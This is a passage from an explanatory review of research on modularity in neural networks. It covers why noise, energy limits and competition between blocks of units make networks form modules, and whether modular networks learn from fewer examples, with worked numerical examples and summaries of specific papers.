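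### Training the connections between modules

*Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2024) directly compares connections within and between modules. The networks receive a 0 or 1 at each time step and must output whether the number of 1s among the last N digits is odd. For N = 3, the string 1011 ends in 011, which contains two 1s, so the answer is no.

Hamidi and colleagues start by training one small recurrent module to solve N = 2. Once its accuracy passes 98%, they freeze it and add a second module for N = 3, a copy of the first that also receives the first module's activity. They repeat this for N = 4 and so on. Ordinary recurrent networks with a similar number of trainable weights soon stopped improving, whereas all but the smallest modular networks solved a new N with each pass of training. One had reached N = 200 when the researchers stopped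 it.

They then froze one kind of connection at a time and copied it unchanged into every new module:

- With the connections within modules frozen after the first task, networks with five units per module still reached about N = 15, compared with about 10 for ordinary networks. With ten units per module, freezing made no visible difference.
- With the connections between modules frozen, the networks failed at once.

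Adding random noise to the connections gave the same ranking, with noise between modules doing more damage than equal noise within them. Modules late in the chain were affected most because errors accumulated along it. During training, connections within modules also changed less from one module to the next than connections between modules did.

The design suits this task unusually well, though Hamidi and colleagues don't make this point. Whether the last N digits contain an odd number of 1s depends only on the answer for the last N − 1 digits one step earlier and the current digit. A new module receives both, since the previous module's activity arrives with a delay of one step. It only has to read the previous answer and combine it with the current digit, which probably explains why almost any reasonable set of connections inside the module will do. On a task with harder subtasks, the connections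 within modules would surely matter more.

The modular networks also differed from the ordinary ones in several ways at once. They grew, froze their old parts and gave each N its own module, while the ordinary networks had a fixed size and retrained the same units on every N. With 15 units per module, the modular design needs 885 units to reach N = 60, whereas the matching ordinary network had 91.

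### How much should modules communicate?

In the digit experiments, accuracy rose as Béna and Goodman added connections between modules, while specialisation fell. An engineer who wants separable parts would therefore keep the connections close to the minimum the task requires and accept some loss of accuracy. If only accuracy matters, there is little reason to restrict them unless wiring is expensive.

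Too few connections can also stop activity from spreading. *Optimal modularity and memory capacity of neural reservoirs* (2017) studied recurrent networks with fixed random connections, in which only the output learns. A signal spread furthest at an intermediate number of links between modules. Suppose that each unit has ten links and switches on when at least three of its neighbours are on, and that a stimulus switches on half of one module. The outcome depends on how many of each unit's links lead to the other module:

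- With two, a unit in the stimulated module has four active neighbours on average, so the rest of the module switches on. Units in the other module then have only two, and it stays silent.
- With three, the first module still switches on fully, which gives units in the other module three active neighbours, and it switches on too.
- With five, units in both modules have only 2.5 active neighbours on average, and the signal spreads much less.

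The best number of long-range connections depends on the threshold, so it would not carry over to another network. The result also concerns how a signal spreads, and a signal that reaches every unit does not help specialisation.

The strength of the connections matters as well as their number, because modules that feed back into each other can amplify each other's activity. If a module retains half of its activity at each step, the activity dies away. But if two such modules each also receive 0.6 of the other's activity, the activity in both grows by 10% per step. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) joined recurrent modules under mathematical conditions that rule out such growth. The combined networks did well on standard tests with few trainable weights, but did much worse without the conditions.

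Some modules need no direct connections. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained two recurrent modules, which shared only an output layer, on one task and then another. With small initial weights, the modules represented similar tasks in similar ways and dissimilar tasks in separate ways, a graded pattern that a single network did not show. With large initial weights, the two designs performed about equally well. The shared output was evidently enough to coordinate the modules, and it also increased specialisation in the digit experiments.

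Complete isolation can even be best when the parts of a task don't need information from each other. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) compared isolated modules with a fully connected network trained on the same objective, which rewarded specialisation. The connected network specialised, but it used many of its connections for inhibition to cancel unwanted signals between groups, and some still got through. The isolated modules had no unwanted signals to cancel and performed better. But an engineer can only isolate modules like this if the division of the task is known before training. If it isn't, a fully connected network can still find a division, though it needs the extra connections to do so.

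## Why do noise and limits on activity produce modules?

A fully connected network can cancel unwanted signals between its groups of units, but the cancellation is only as accurate as the units themselves. Neurons in the brain are noisy, in that the same stimulus produces a slightly different response each time, and a neuron's response usually varies more when the neuron is more active. Activity also uses energy. Noise and energy use might each favour modules, and the two explanations share much of their mathematics.

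### Noise in networks of switches

In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved small networks of on/off nodes. A table set each node's next state from the current states of a few other nodes. At every step, each node had about a 1% chance of being flipped to the wrong state by noise. One task was to compute two ANDs, each from its own pair of inputs. The networks that evolved with noise consisted of two unconnected modules, one for each AND. Without noise, and with everything else the same, the evolved networks looked like random graphs.

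Noise probably splits the network because an error in one module cannot reach the other if nothing connects them. When the two ANDs shared an input, the networks still split into two modules, connected only by the links needed to pass on the shared input. But noise did not divide the network in a task where one AND fed into the next. Only three answers were possible in that task, and the network stored them as patterns spread over all its nodes.

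### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues tested the same idea in networks that learn by gradient descent. They used the task from the first section, in which each of four outputs depends only on its own input, through a randomly generated curve. The units pass positive totals on unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.1. During training, random noise disturbed the activity $h$ of every hidden unit, with a variance of

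$$\langle\eta^2\rangle=\sigma^2|h|^{\alpha}$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and α sets how it depends on activity. With σ = 0.1, a unit with an activity of 4 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 if α is 0, 0.2 if α is 1, and 0.4 if α is 2. The first case is additive noise, which is the same for every unit. The second resembles the Poisson-like noise of many real neurons, and the third is multiplicative noise, which is proportional to the activity.

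Networks without noise or with additive noise mixed the four channels. With Poisson-like or multiplicative noise, the weights separated into four modules. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but worsened the fit to the four curves, at least in small networks.

### How noise turns into a penalty

Noise that averages zero might seem to cancel out over many examples, but it doesn't when the loss is a squared error. Take one hidden unit that sends its activity $h$ to an output through a weight $w$:

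1. The noise $\eta$ changes the output by $w\eta$.
2. If the output was already wrong by $e$, the squared error becomes $(e+w\eta)^2=e^2+2ew\eta+w^2\eta^2$.
3. The middle term averages zero, because $\eta$ is as often positive as negative. The last term averages $w^2\sigma^2|h|^{\alpha}$.
4. Noise in different units is independent, so the extra errors simply add up over all the units and outputs.

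The total extra loss is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_j|h_j|^{\alpha}\sum_k w_{kj}^2$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$. If a unit has an activity of 2 and outgoing weights of 1 and 0.5, multiplicative noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.01 × 4 × 1.25 = 0.05 to the loss. Training with noise is therefore, on average, like training without noise but with a penalty on each unit's activity multiplied by its squared outgoing weights. Qian and colleagues call this the weighted-activity penalty.

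The formula is exact only for the last hidden layer, since noise in earlier layers passes through further nonlinear units. Qian and colleagues apply it to each pair of neighbouring layers and add up the results, ignoring how errors spread beyond the next layer. The approximation is good enough that networks trained with the penalty and no noise formed the same four modules.

With additive noise, α is 0 and the activity term is always 1, which leaves only the sum of the squared weights, an L2 penalty. The earlier example of two rotated signals showed that this penalty is the same for blended and separate channels, so additive noise does not favour separating them.

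Making the noise depend on activity is not enough either if the units are linear. When the inputs are independent and average zero, the average squared activity of a linear unit is proportional to the sum of its squared incoming weights. Multiplicative noise then adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_j\left(\sum_k w_{kj}^2\right)\left(\sum_i v_{ji}^2\right)$$

where $v_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$. In the example of two rotated signals, both brackets equal 1 for each hidden unit at every angle, so blending is still free. Linear networks with multiplicative noise did indeed stay blended.

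Linear networks can form modules in one special case, when only one input is active at a time and the noise is Poisson-like. The second bracket then becomes the sum of the absolute incoming weights, so blending the signals raises the penalty, as it does with L1. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network under these conditions, and it gave each input its own group of hidden units.

### What other penalties do

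For nonlinear units, Qian and colleagues could only approximate the penalty. In their approximation, the slope of a unit's response scales the penalty, so the penalty should matter less for units whose response flattens at high inputs, such as tanh and sigmoid units. They tested this prediction and a range of other penalties on the four-function task:

| Added to training | Result |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty | No modules |
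| L1 penalty | Very sparse weights, no stable modules |
| Plain activity penalty | Modules, but some units stay inactive for good |
| Weighted-activity penalty | Modules |
| Weighted-activity penalty, with tanh or sigmoid units | Much weaker modules |
| Dropout of 5% of units | Modules |

A plain activity penalty adds up the squared activities and ignores the weights. It can push a unit's activity to zero so early in training that the unit never recovers. A penalty weighted by each unit's outgoing weights hardly affects a unit whose outgoing weights are small, so that unit can become active again if the network needs it.

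Dropout produces modules because it is a form of noise. If training switches off a unit of activity $h$ with probability $p$, the average squared disturbance is $ph^2$, which grows with activity as it does for multiplicative noise. This may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' digit classifiers more modular than their shuffled copies, a result that had seemed surprising. The weak result for tanh units also resembles Yang and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks with saturating units formed few clusters, although Yang's tasks and networks were very different.

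The task above splits perfectly into four parts, but Qian and colleagues also tried two tasks that require some blending. In one, the network had to combine the second and third inputs before applying the curves, and in the other, it had to combine the second and third results afterwards. With the weighted-activity penalty, the first network blended the two channels in its first layer and kept all four apart from then on. The second network kept four modules until its last layer, where it combined the two results. Both networks blended signals only where the task required it, so the penalty did not simply impose four modules on every task.

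The modules also made the networks more tolerant of noise. Qian and colleagues trained networks without noise, using either the weighted-activity penalty or L2, then tested them with multiplicative noise. With enough training data, the networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty became modular and made smaller errors than the L2 networks. A blended network has to cancel the effects of irrelevant inputs, and noise makes the cancellation inexact. A serious limitation is that the amount of data needed to find the modules grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

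### Why saving activity keeps variables apart

The approximation does not explain very clearly why blending should incur a larger penalty in nonlinear units. Research on energy use offers a simpler explanation. Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so a neuron that represents a quantity with negative values needs a constant baseline of activity to keep its firing rate from falling below zero. A higher baseline uses more energy.

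Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that under these conditions the representation with the lowest penalty gives each unit at most one variable, provided that the variables are statistically independent. Variables are independent when knowing one tells you nothing about the others. In their simulations, the variables separated only when units were non-negative and both activity and weights were penalised. They later corrected one of their theorems, which also requires each unit's activity to be a linear function of the variables.

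*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* replaces independence with a weaker condition. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a network that represents its inputs in a hidden layer and must then reproduce them exactly. Each hidden unit's activity is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a baseline, and cannot be negative. The network minimises the average squared activity plus λ times the squared weights.

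Separate units already make the weight cost as low as it can be for a given strength of signal, but so do some blended designs, such as rotations. The choice between them therefore depends on activity. A unit's average squared activity equals its variance plus the square of its baseline. Suppose that two variables, x and y, each range from −1 to 1, and compare two designs:

- Two separate units carry x and y. Each can fall to −1, so each needs a baseline of 1.
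- Two blended units carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Their baselines depend on which combinations of x and y occur.

If the data fill the whole square evenly, x and y are sometimes both close to −1. The first blended unit then falls to −√2, and so does the second when x is −1 and y is 1. Both need a baseline of √2, or 1.41. But suppose that the data fill only the diamond where |x| + |y| is at most 1, so that when one variable is at an extreme, the other must be zero. The blended units then never fall below −0.71, and a baseline of 0.71 is enough. The average squared activities, summed over the two units, are:

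| Data | Separate units | Blended units |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Diamond | 2.33 | 1.33 |

Separate units need less activity for the square, while blended units need less for the diamond. The variables are uncorrelated in both cases, so correlation cannot explain the difference.

### The exact condition

In the general case, let $w_j$ be the weight with which a possible blended unit carries variable $j$, and let $\bar s_j$ be that variable after subtracting its average. The optimal network keeps all the variables separate exactly when

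$$\left(\min_i\sum_j w_j\bar s_j^{(i)}\right)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle>\sum_j\left(w_j\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\right)^2$$

for every possible set of weights, where $i$ runs over the data points. Any variable that extends further below its average than above it must first have its sign reversed. On the left are the squared baseline of the blended unit and a correction for correlations between the variables. On the right are the squared baselines of the separate units. For weights of 1 and 1, the square gives 4 > 2 and the diamond gives 1 < 2. If the inequality fails for even one blend, at least some units will mix variables. Interestingly, λ does not appear, so the relative cost of weights and activity has no effect on the outcome.

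In an equivalent geometric test, the baselines and correlations define an ellipse, and the variables stay separate if the smallest convex shape around the data contains that ellipse. For both the square and the diamond, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but sticks out of the diamond. Equal cuts to the square's four corners could remove about 17% of its area before touching the circle.

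Separate units can therefore represent variables that depend heavily on each other. If x and y are each either −1 or 1 and match 90% of the time, x predicts y very well, but all four combinations still occur. Separate units have a total squared activity of 4, against 6 for the two blended units above. The variables are range independent, meaning that each can reach its extremes whatever the value of the other, which is enough for separate units to be optimal.

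Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues confirmed the condition by finding datasets where removing a single point changed the best solution from keeping the variables separate to blending them. Across many generated datasets, the condition predicted which networks would blend their variables, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

The sensitivity to single points comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very rare combinations. In practice, a combination probably has to occur often enough to affect the loss noticeably.

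The theory also assumes that the inputs present the variables separately, or at least along perpendicular directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) removes this restriction. If two variables affect the inputs in similar ways, the cost on weights favours representing them in similar ways too. This can make a network blend variables it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. The new condition still determines exactly when the variables stay separate, but checking it requires knowing how the variables produce the inputs, which nobody knows for photographs or text.

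### Tests in nonlinear networks

The theorems cover linear networks, so Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues tested their main prediction in nonlinear ones. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all combinations of region and position were equally common, separate hidden units represented the two.

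They then made the two answers depend on each other in several ways. Removing the combinations at the corners, where both answers were extreme, caused more and more blending. Making some combinations more common than others while keeping the corners caused less blending for the same amount of dependence. The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder and in a network that learned from realistic images.

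Missing corners can arise in recurrent networks. Suppose a network has to produce two waves, cos(t) and cos(2t). Whenever the first is at 1 or −1, the second is at 1, so the corner where both are at −1 is missing. Both theory and simulations indicate that a network should blend waves like these, where one frequency is a whole multiple of the other. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values, and the network keeps them separate.

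This could help explain grid cells, whose modules each have their own spacing. Khona and colleagues' theory of competing local interactions explains why the spacing jumps from one module to the next. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues argue that the brain keeps the different spacings in separate cells because the ratios between them are not whole numbers, so separating them requires less activity than blending them in the same cells.

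### Two experiments on the brain's map of space

Recordings from real grid cells also provided a test. In 2019, Boccara and colleagues found that grid patterns warped towards places where animals received rewards, so the cells carried information about both space and reward. That year, Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid patterns but left them purely spatial.

Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed throughout each day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. Butler's team alternated between fixed locations and random ones, which made every combination possible. Position and reward were still not statistically independent, because rewards were more common in some places than others. Range independence can therefore explain the difference between the teams' results, but statistical independence cannot.

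Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues reproduced the effect in a recurrent network that had to report its own position and its distance and direction from a reward. They varied the proportion of simulated rooms with fixed rewards. The network used separate units for its own position and the reward's relative location until every room had fixed rewards, when the same units encoded both. However, the theory was explaining two earlier experiments, and other differences between them might also have affected the cells. An experiment that varied only the missing combinations would be a much stronger test.

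In recordings, a neuron can appear to respond to a mixture of variables because researchers did not measure the one it represents. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues showed this in the same work by simulating an animal keeping track of three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit represented one object, but when they analysed the units as if they knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

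### Groups of units that compete for inputs

A designer can also limit activity directly, by allowing only part of a layer to respond to each input. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of 512 units into blocks, usually four. For each image, the block with the strongest total response stays active and the others output zero. Because the responses themselves determine which block stays active, the network has no separate router, unlike a mixture of experts.

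If training rewarded only correct answers, one block could take over, because a block that responded slightly more strongly would win more images, learn more from them and win even more. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore add two terms to the loss, neither of which depends on the images' labels. One favours a clear winner for each image, and the other favours equal use of the blocks over a whole batch.

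They trained small convolutional networks on photographs from 100 categories and compared them with ordinary networks and with networks trained using Golechha and colleagues' penalty on weights between clusters. To measure specialisation, they calculated the mutual information between an image's category and its strongest block. This is 0 if the two are unrelated and cannot exceed 1.39 with four blocks.

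| Training | Accuracy | Information shared by category and block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Penalty on weights between blocks | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Competition made the blocks much more selective and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Categories from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same block about three times as often as expected by chance. This supports the earlier suspicion that a penalty on weights alone does not determine what each cluster does. The method also worked in a small vision transformer, where the shared information rose from 0.07 to 1.12 while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

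The ablation results are weaker. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the block that most often won its images, then removed one block at a time. In the second of the network's three hidden layers, removing a block lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on its own categories and 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. The gap was almost as large in an ordinary network, at 10.6. In the third layer, competition made a clear difference, with a gap of 18.2 against 6.8 in the ordinary network. Mutual information therefore seems to overstate how much more the network with competition depends on specialised blocks than the ordinary one does.

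The limit on activity was also needed to teach the blocks to work alone. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept the two extra terms but let all the blocks stay active during training, the blocks still came to prefer different categories. However, accuracy dropped when only one block could respond during testing, because the blocks had learned to rely on each other. Similarly, EMO's experts became usable in small sets only after training had confined each document to a pool.

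With more blocks, the divisions became finer, but the finer groups were only loosely subdivisions of the broader ones. Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with four and eight blocks. Of the pairs of categories that shared a block in the first network, 28% also shared one in the second. This figure would be 14% by chance, and about 48% if four equal groups had split cleanly into eight.

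### Where the explanations agree and differ

With multiplicative noise, Qian and colleagues' linear networks stayed blended, while Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues proved that separate units can be the best solution for a linear network. These results are compatible because Dorrell's units could not be negative, whereas Qian's linear units could, so they could blend without a baseline or any extra penalty. Units that are inactive or nearly inactive for negative totals do need a baseline to blend, which probably partly explains why Qian's nonlinear networks separated the four channels.

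Noise that doesn't depend on activity produced modules for McCourt and colleagues but not for Qian and colleagues. The nodes in McCourt's networks can only be on or off, so they cannot carry a rotated mixture of two signals, which rules out the blended designs that make L2 ineffective. The finding that noise favours fewer connections therefore does not necessarily apply to networks with continuous activity.

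Qian and colleagues did not test one prediction of the energy theory. They drew their four inputs independently from the full range, so every combination of extremes could occur, and both theories predict modules in that case. If they removed those combinations, the energy theory suggests that the network should start to blend its channels, even though the task would still split into four separate functions. The noise penalty should behave similarly, since it also falls when units are less active, but Qian and colleagues' formula does not show how much data one could remove before blending gave a lower penalty than keeping the channels separate.

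It is hard to tell whether noise or energy use makes neurons in the brain specialise, because both rise with activity. The two theories make different predictions for a neuron with weak outgoing connections. Its noise hardly affects other neurons, so the noise theory predicts little pressure on it to specialise. The energy theory still predicts pressure, because the neuron uses energy however weak its connections are. Comparing specialisation in neurons with weak and strong outputs could separate the two theories, although many other factors also make these neurons differ.

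The competing blocks are modules in a different sense from those in Qian's and Dorrell's networks, where all the modules are active at once and each carries a different variable. In Rossigneux and Haroun's layer, each block handles a different set of images and only one responds at a time, so the layer could not represent an object's identity in one block and its position in another. A designer must also choose the number of blocks, whereas with the noise penalty, the task determined the number of modules.

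The energy theory identifies the lowest-energy representation but does not show that training will find it. It also assumes that the variables are known in advance and that the network must reproduce all of them. An image classifier or a language model has no predefined list of variables to reproduce, and can discard any information that does not help with its task.

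## Does a modular network learn from fewer examples?

The benefit that researchers most often claim for modularity is learning from less data. In this section, that means doing well on new inputs from the same range as the training examples, after training on fewer examples. Long-range generalisation is a separate benefit and needs separate evidence.

### Why the data needed grows so fast

Suppose a learner needs examples at 10 evenly spaced points to draw a curve with one input. A function of two inputs then needs a grid of 100 points, a function of four inputs needs 10,000, and a function of ten inputs needs 10 billion. If the learner assumes only that the function is smooth, it can't skip any part of the grid, because the function could have a bump there that no other example reveals. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. The number of examples needed depends on the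 number of independent ways the inputs vary, which for photographs is far smaller than the number of pixels.

In the modular four-function task of Qian and colleagues, a learner that knew which input each output depends on would need about 10 examples instead of 10,000, because each example gives a point on all four curves.

### A formula for the error

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, calculated how far a modular design could reduce the number of training examples needed. They treat a network as a weighted sum of fixed random features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights. The target function is a sum of infinitely many of these features, but a network with $p$ parameters can use only the first $p$. Later features matter less, but their importance falls more slowly when the function has more inputs. With $D$ inputs,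 about $\Omega^{2D}$ features matter, where Ω is a constant. Fitting the formula to their experiments gave Ω = 1.57, so each extra input multiplies the number of features that matter by about 2.5.

For a network with one output and $n$ training examples, their expected test error simplifies to

$$E=T_D(1+F)+(c-T_D)\left(1-\frac{\min(n,p)}{p}\right),\qquad T_D=c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-D}}$$

$c$ is the average squared value of the correct answer, which is also the error of a network that always outputs zero. $T_D$ is the part of $c$ that lies outside the first $p$ features, so no amount of data removes it. $F$ is the extra error from fitting the weights to answers that those features cannot fully represent. It equals $\min(n,p)/(|n-p|-1)$ and is largest when $n$ is close to $p$. The last term is the part of the function that the network could represent but has too few examples to determine, and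 it disappears once $n$ reaches $p$.

Now suppose that the function is a sum of parts, each of which depends on only $b$ combinations of the inputs, and that the network consists of modules of the same form. The error becomes

$$E=T_b(1+F)+(Db+c-T_b)\left(1-\frac{\min(n,p)}{p}\right)$$

The unreachable part now depends on $b$ instead of $D$. The new quantity $Db$ represents the coefficients that determine which combinations of inputs a module receives. If $n$ is larger than $p$, the last term vanishes and $D$ no longer appears. For example, with the fitted values of $c$ (1.15) and Ω, 1,000 parameters and 2,000 examples, the formulas give these errors:

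| Inputs | Ordinary network | Modular network with $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 2.04 | 0.03 |

With nine inputs, the ordinary network does worse than one that always answers zero.

Boopathy and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the number of examples a modular network needs is independent of the number of inputs, $D$. Their proof requires $p$ to be larger than $Db$, and $D$ drops out only when the number of examples, $n$, is larger than $p$, so $n$ must grow at least in proportion to $D$. With 100 inputs and $b=1$, a network needs more than 100 examples however simple the parts are. That is still far fewer than exponential growth would require.

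A more serious limitation is that the formula treats the output as a linear function of the coefficients that feed each module, so finding the right combinations of inputs is no harder than estimating $Db$ extra numbers. In a real network, those coefficients act through the module's nonlinear units, and gradient descent can settle on the wrong ones. The theorem therefore shows the benefit of having the right division but leaves out most of the difficulty of finding it.

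### Aiming the modules at the right inputs

Boopathy and colleagues used a task in which the answer is a sum of wavy curves, each depending on one random direction in the input space. Modular networks with random starting weights needed more examples than ordinary fully connected ones. Their modules had the right form, but training did not align them with the right directions.

The remedy is a rule that chooses each module's direction before ordinary training begins. For a candidate direction, the rule calculates

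$$y^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ lists the training answers and $K$ contains the similarity of every pair of examples, judged only by their positions along that direction. The result is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a module could reproduce the answers.

Take two examples with answers 1 and −1. The result is 2 if the direction gives them a similarity of 0, but 20 if it gives them a similarity of 0.9, because the module needs large weights to give very different answers to nearly identical inputs. When both answers are 1, raising the similarity from 0 to 0.9 lowers the result from 2 to 1.05. The rule therefore favours directions that bring together examples with similar answers and separate those with different ones. The rule adjusts each module's direction by gradient descent to lower the result, and then the whole network trains as usual.

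With this rule, modular networks needed fewer examples than either alternative, and their directions closely matched the true ones. The advantage persisted as the number of inputs rose to nine. But the number of examples needed still grew with the number of inputs, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

They counted the examples needed to reach a test error of 1.5, which seems to be a low bar. If each curve is a sum of three sine waves, as in their illustration of the task, a network that always answers zero would also average an error of 1.5. The comparison may therefore show how much data a network needs to match that result, and the gap could be different at a useful level of accuracy.

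A clearer comparison comes from a variant in which each curve depended on the input's distance from some point instead of its position along a direction. With five inputs, five curves and 1,000 examples, the average test error was 1.30 for the ordinary network, 0.56 for the modular one and 0.39 for the modular one with the rule.

The other main test used photographs. Each input consisted of several CIFAR-10 photographs joined together as one long list of numbers, and the network had to label all of them. With six photographs per input and a million training inputs, the networks labelled this share of the photographs correctly:

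| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% |
| Modular | 45.7% |
| Modular, with the rule | 50.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. All the modules had identical weights, because each part of the task is the same job. A module could learn from photographs in all six positions, while the ordinary network had to learn to recognise a cat in each position separately. The modular design's 2.8-point gain may come more from this sharing than from dividing the task. The further 4.8 points come from the rule, which was the only difference between the two modular networks. Even without the rule, ordinary training partly found the division, since the module that the researchers plotted ended up responding mostly to one photograph.

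Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separated the value of knowing the parts from the value of sharing weights. Their images consist of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, the rest contain noise, and the network has to say which version is present. They proved how the number of examples scales for three designs trained by methods like gradient descent. The last column takes 10 patches of 100 numbers and ignores constants, logarithms and the noise level:

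| Design | Examples needed | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $k^2d$ | 10,000 |
| One unit per patch, separate weights | at most $k(k+d)$ | 1,100 |
| One unit per patch, shared weights | at most $k+d$ | 110 |

Knowing where the patches are reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 10, and sharing weights reduces it by about another factor of 10. A fully connected network that doesn't know the division needs only $k$ times as many examples here, not exponentially more, because the task comes down to finding one simple pattern.

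### What it costs to find the modules

Qian and colleagues asked how many examples a network needs to discover the division by itself. In their task, the network has to find out that an output ignores three of its four inputs. An input is irrelevant if the output's slope with respect to that input is zero everywhere, so the learner has to estimate slopes from the examples:

1. Close to any example, the function is nearly straight. A small change in the output is then the sum of each input's change multiplied by its slope.
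2. With $D$ inputs there are $D$ unknown slopes, so the learner needs about $D$ other examples nearby to solve for them. The function's curvature makes the estimates less exact, which raises the number to $\beta D$, with β somewhat above 1.
3. Suppose that "nearby" means inside a small cube, and that the full range of each input is $m$ times as wide as the cube. The cube then fills only $1/m^D$ of the whole space.
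4. For that cube to contain $\beta D$ randomly placed examples, the total must be about

$$N^*\approx\beta D\,m^D$$

With $m=10$ and β set to 1, the numbers are as follows:

| Inputs | Examples to discover the structure | Examples if told the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 10 |
| 8 | 800 million | 10 |

They then measured how many examples a network needs before modules appear. They trained networks with different numbers of inputs, using the weighted-activity penalty that favours modules, and counted modules from the jump between eigenvalues. As the number of examples rose, the jump grew along an S-shaped curve. They took the midpoint of that curve as the number of examples needed. This number grew exponentially with the number of inputs, as the argument predicts. However, the test measures when the wiring becomes modular, and a network could predict accurately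 before then.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Boopathy and colleagues. Their modular network begins with modules of the right form, and the formula makes it easy to find the right inputs for them. The network of Qian and colleagues begins fully connected and can learn any function of all its inputs, including functions that don't divide into parts. The penalty steers it towards a modular solution once the data support one, but it still needs data to rule out the others. Knowing the right division saves an enormous number of examples, but finding it by general-purpose training may take as many as it would have saved.

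### Learning that parts exist without knowing which

The exponential growth in the number of examples needed applies to a learner that considers every smooth function. A learner that assumes the function is a sum of simple parts can need far fewer examples, even if it doesn't know the parts. Yuan and Zhou (2015), in *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in High Dimensional Additive Models*, studied sums of one-input curves when there are many possible inputs. Depending on how smooth the curves are and how many inputs there are, the best achievable error shrinks either as fast as in linear regression or as fast as for a single curve. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) allows parts that combine two or more inputs, and shows that an extension of a standard statistical method comes close to the best possible rate without knowing in advance how smooth each part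 is.

These results are about statistical methods designed for sums, but ordinary networks can find the parts too. *Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies sums of $M$ polynomials, each depending on one direction in the space of $D$ inputs. It proves that a network with one hidden layer, trained by a form of gradient descent, can learn many such functions from roughly $MD^{\,p-1}$ examples. Here $p$ is the information exponent (not the number of parameters), which measures how hard a polynomial's direction is to detect. If a polynomial has an overall upward trend along its direction, then $p$ is 1, and averaging the inputs weighted by their answers reveals the direction. The polynomial $x^3-3x$ has no linear or quadratic trend when the inputs follow a bell curve, so $p$ is 3 and the direction is harder to detect.

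With 100 inputs, five directions, $p=3$ and polynomials of degree 5, the formula gives about 50,000 examples. Methods that cannot learn their own features need about $D^5$, or 10 billion. The network finds the parts because each hidden unit starts slightly closer to some directions than to others, and training amplifies the difference until the unit aligns with a single direction. In a simulation with 64 inputs and 16 directions, some of the 8,192 hidden units each ended up almost perfectly aligned with one direction.

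Here specialisation emerges from a polynomial amount of data, without any penalty designed to produce it. However, a polynomial of fixed degree cannot have a separate bump in every cell of a grid, so the curse of dimensionality is much weaker from the start. The proof also requires that the directions be nearly perpendicular and that there be no more than about $\sqrt{D}$ of them.

*Precision Machine Learning* (2022) found something similar in fully connected networks trained on formulas that combine only a few inputs at each step. For a general function of $d$ inputs, the error should shrink as $N^{-2/d}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. At least in smaller networks, it usually shrank as if $d$ were the largest number of inputs combined in any one step. If a formula combines four inputs two at a time, 100 times as many parameters would then cut the error by a factor of 100 instead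 of 10. Networks with the formula's structure built in performed similarly, so the fully connected networks had apparently learned to use much of that structure. These results measure how error changes with the size of the network, not with the number of examples.

There are also tasks on which an ordinary network never finds the parts. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, considered inputs that come from several clusters, each with its own function to learn. A further function is added to the answers in one cluster and subtracted in another, so it cancels out when averaged over all the data. They proved that on such data, the hidden units of an ordinary network never align with the direction of this added function, even with unlimited data.

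A mixture of experts can learn this task. Small random differences at the start lead different experts to start to learn the functions of different clusters. The router then learns which inputs each expert handles best, and once it has separated the clusters, the hidden function no longer cancels out. This takes about $D^{\,p-1}$ examples, as for a single function. The designers supplied the experts and the router, but the network learned the clusters in training.

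The proof depends on training in four separate phases, with the routing rule changing between them, which is not how engineers train language models. The number of examples needed can also be much higher than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. With 200 inputs and $p=3$, it gives 40,000 examples, but the simulation used more than 13 million, with a new one at each step.

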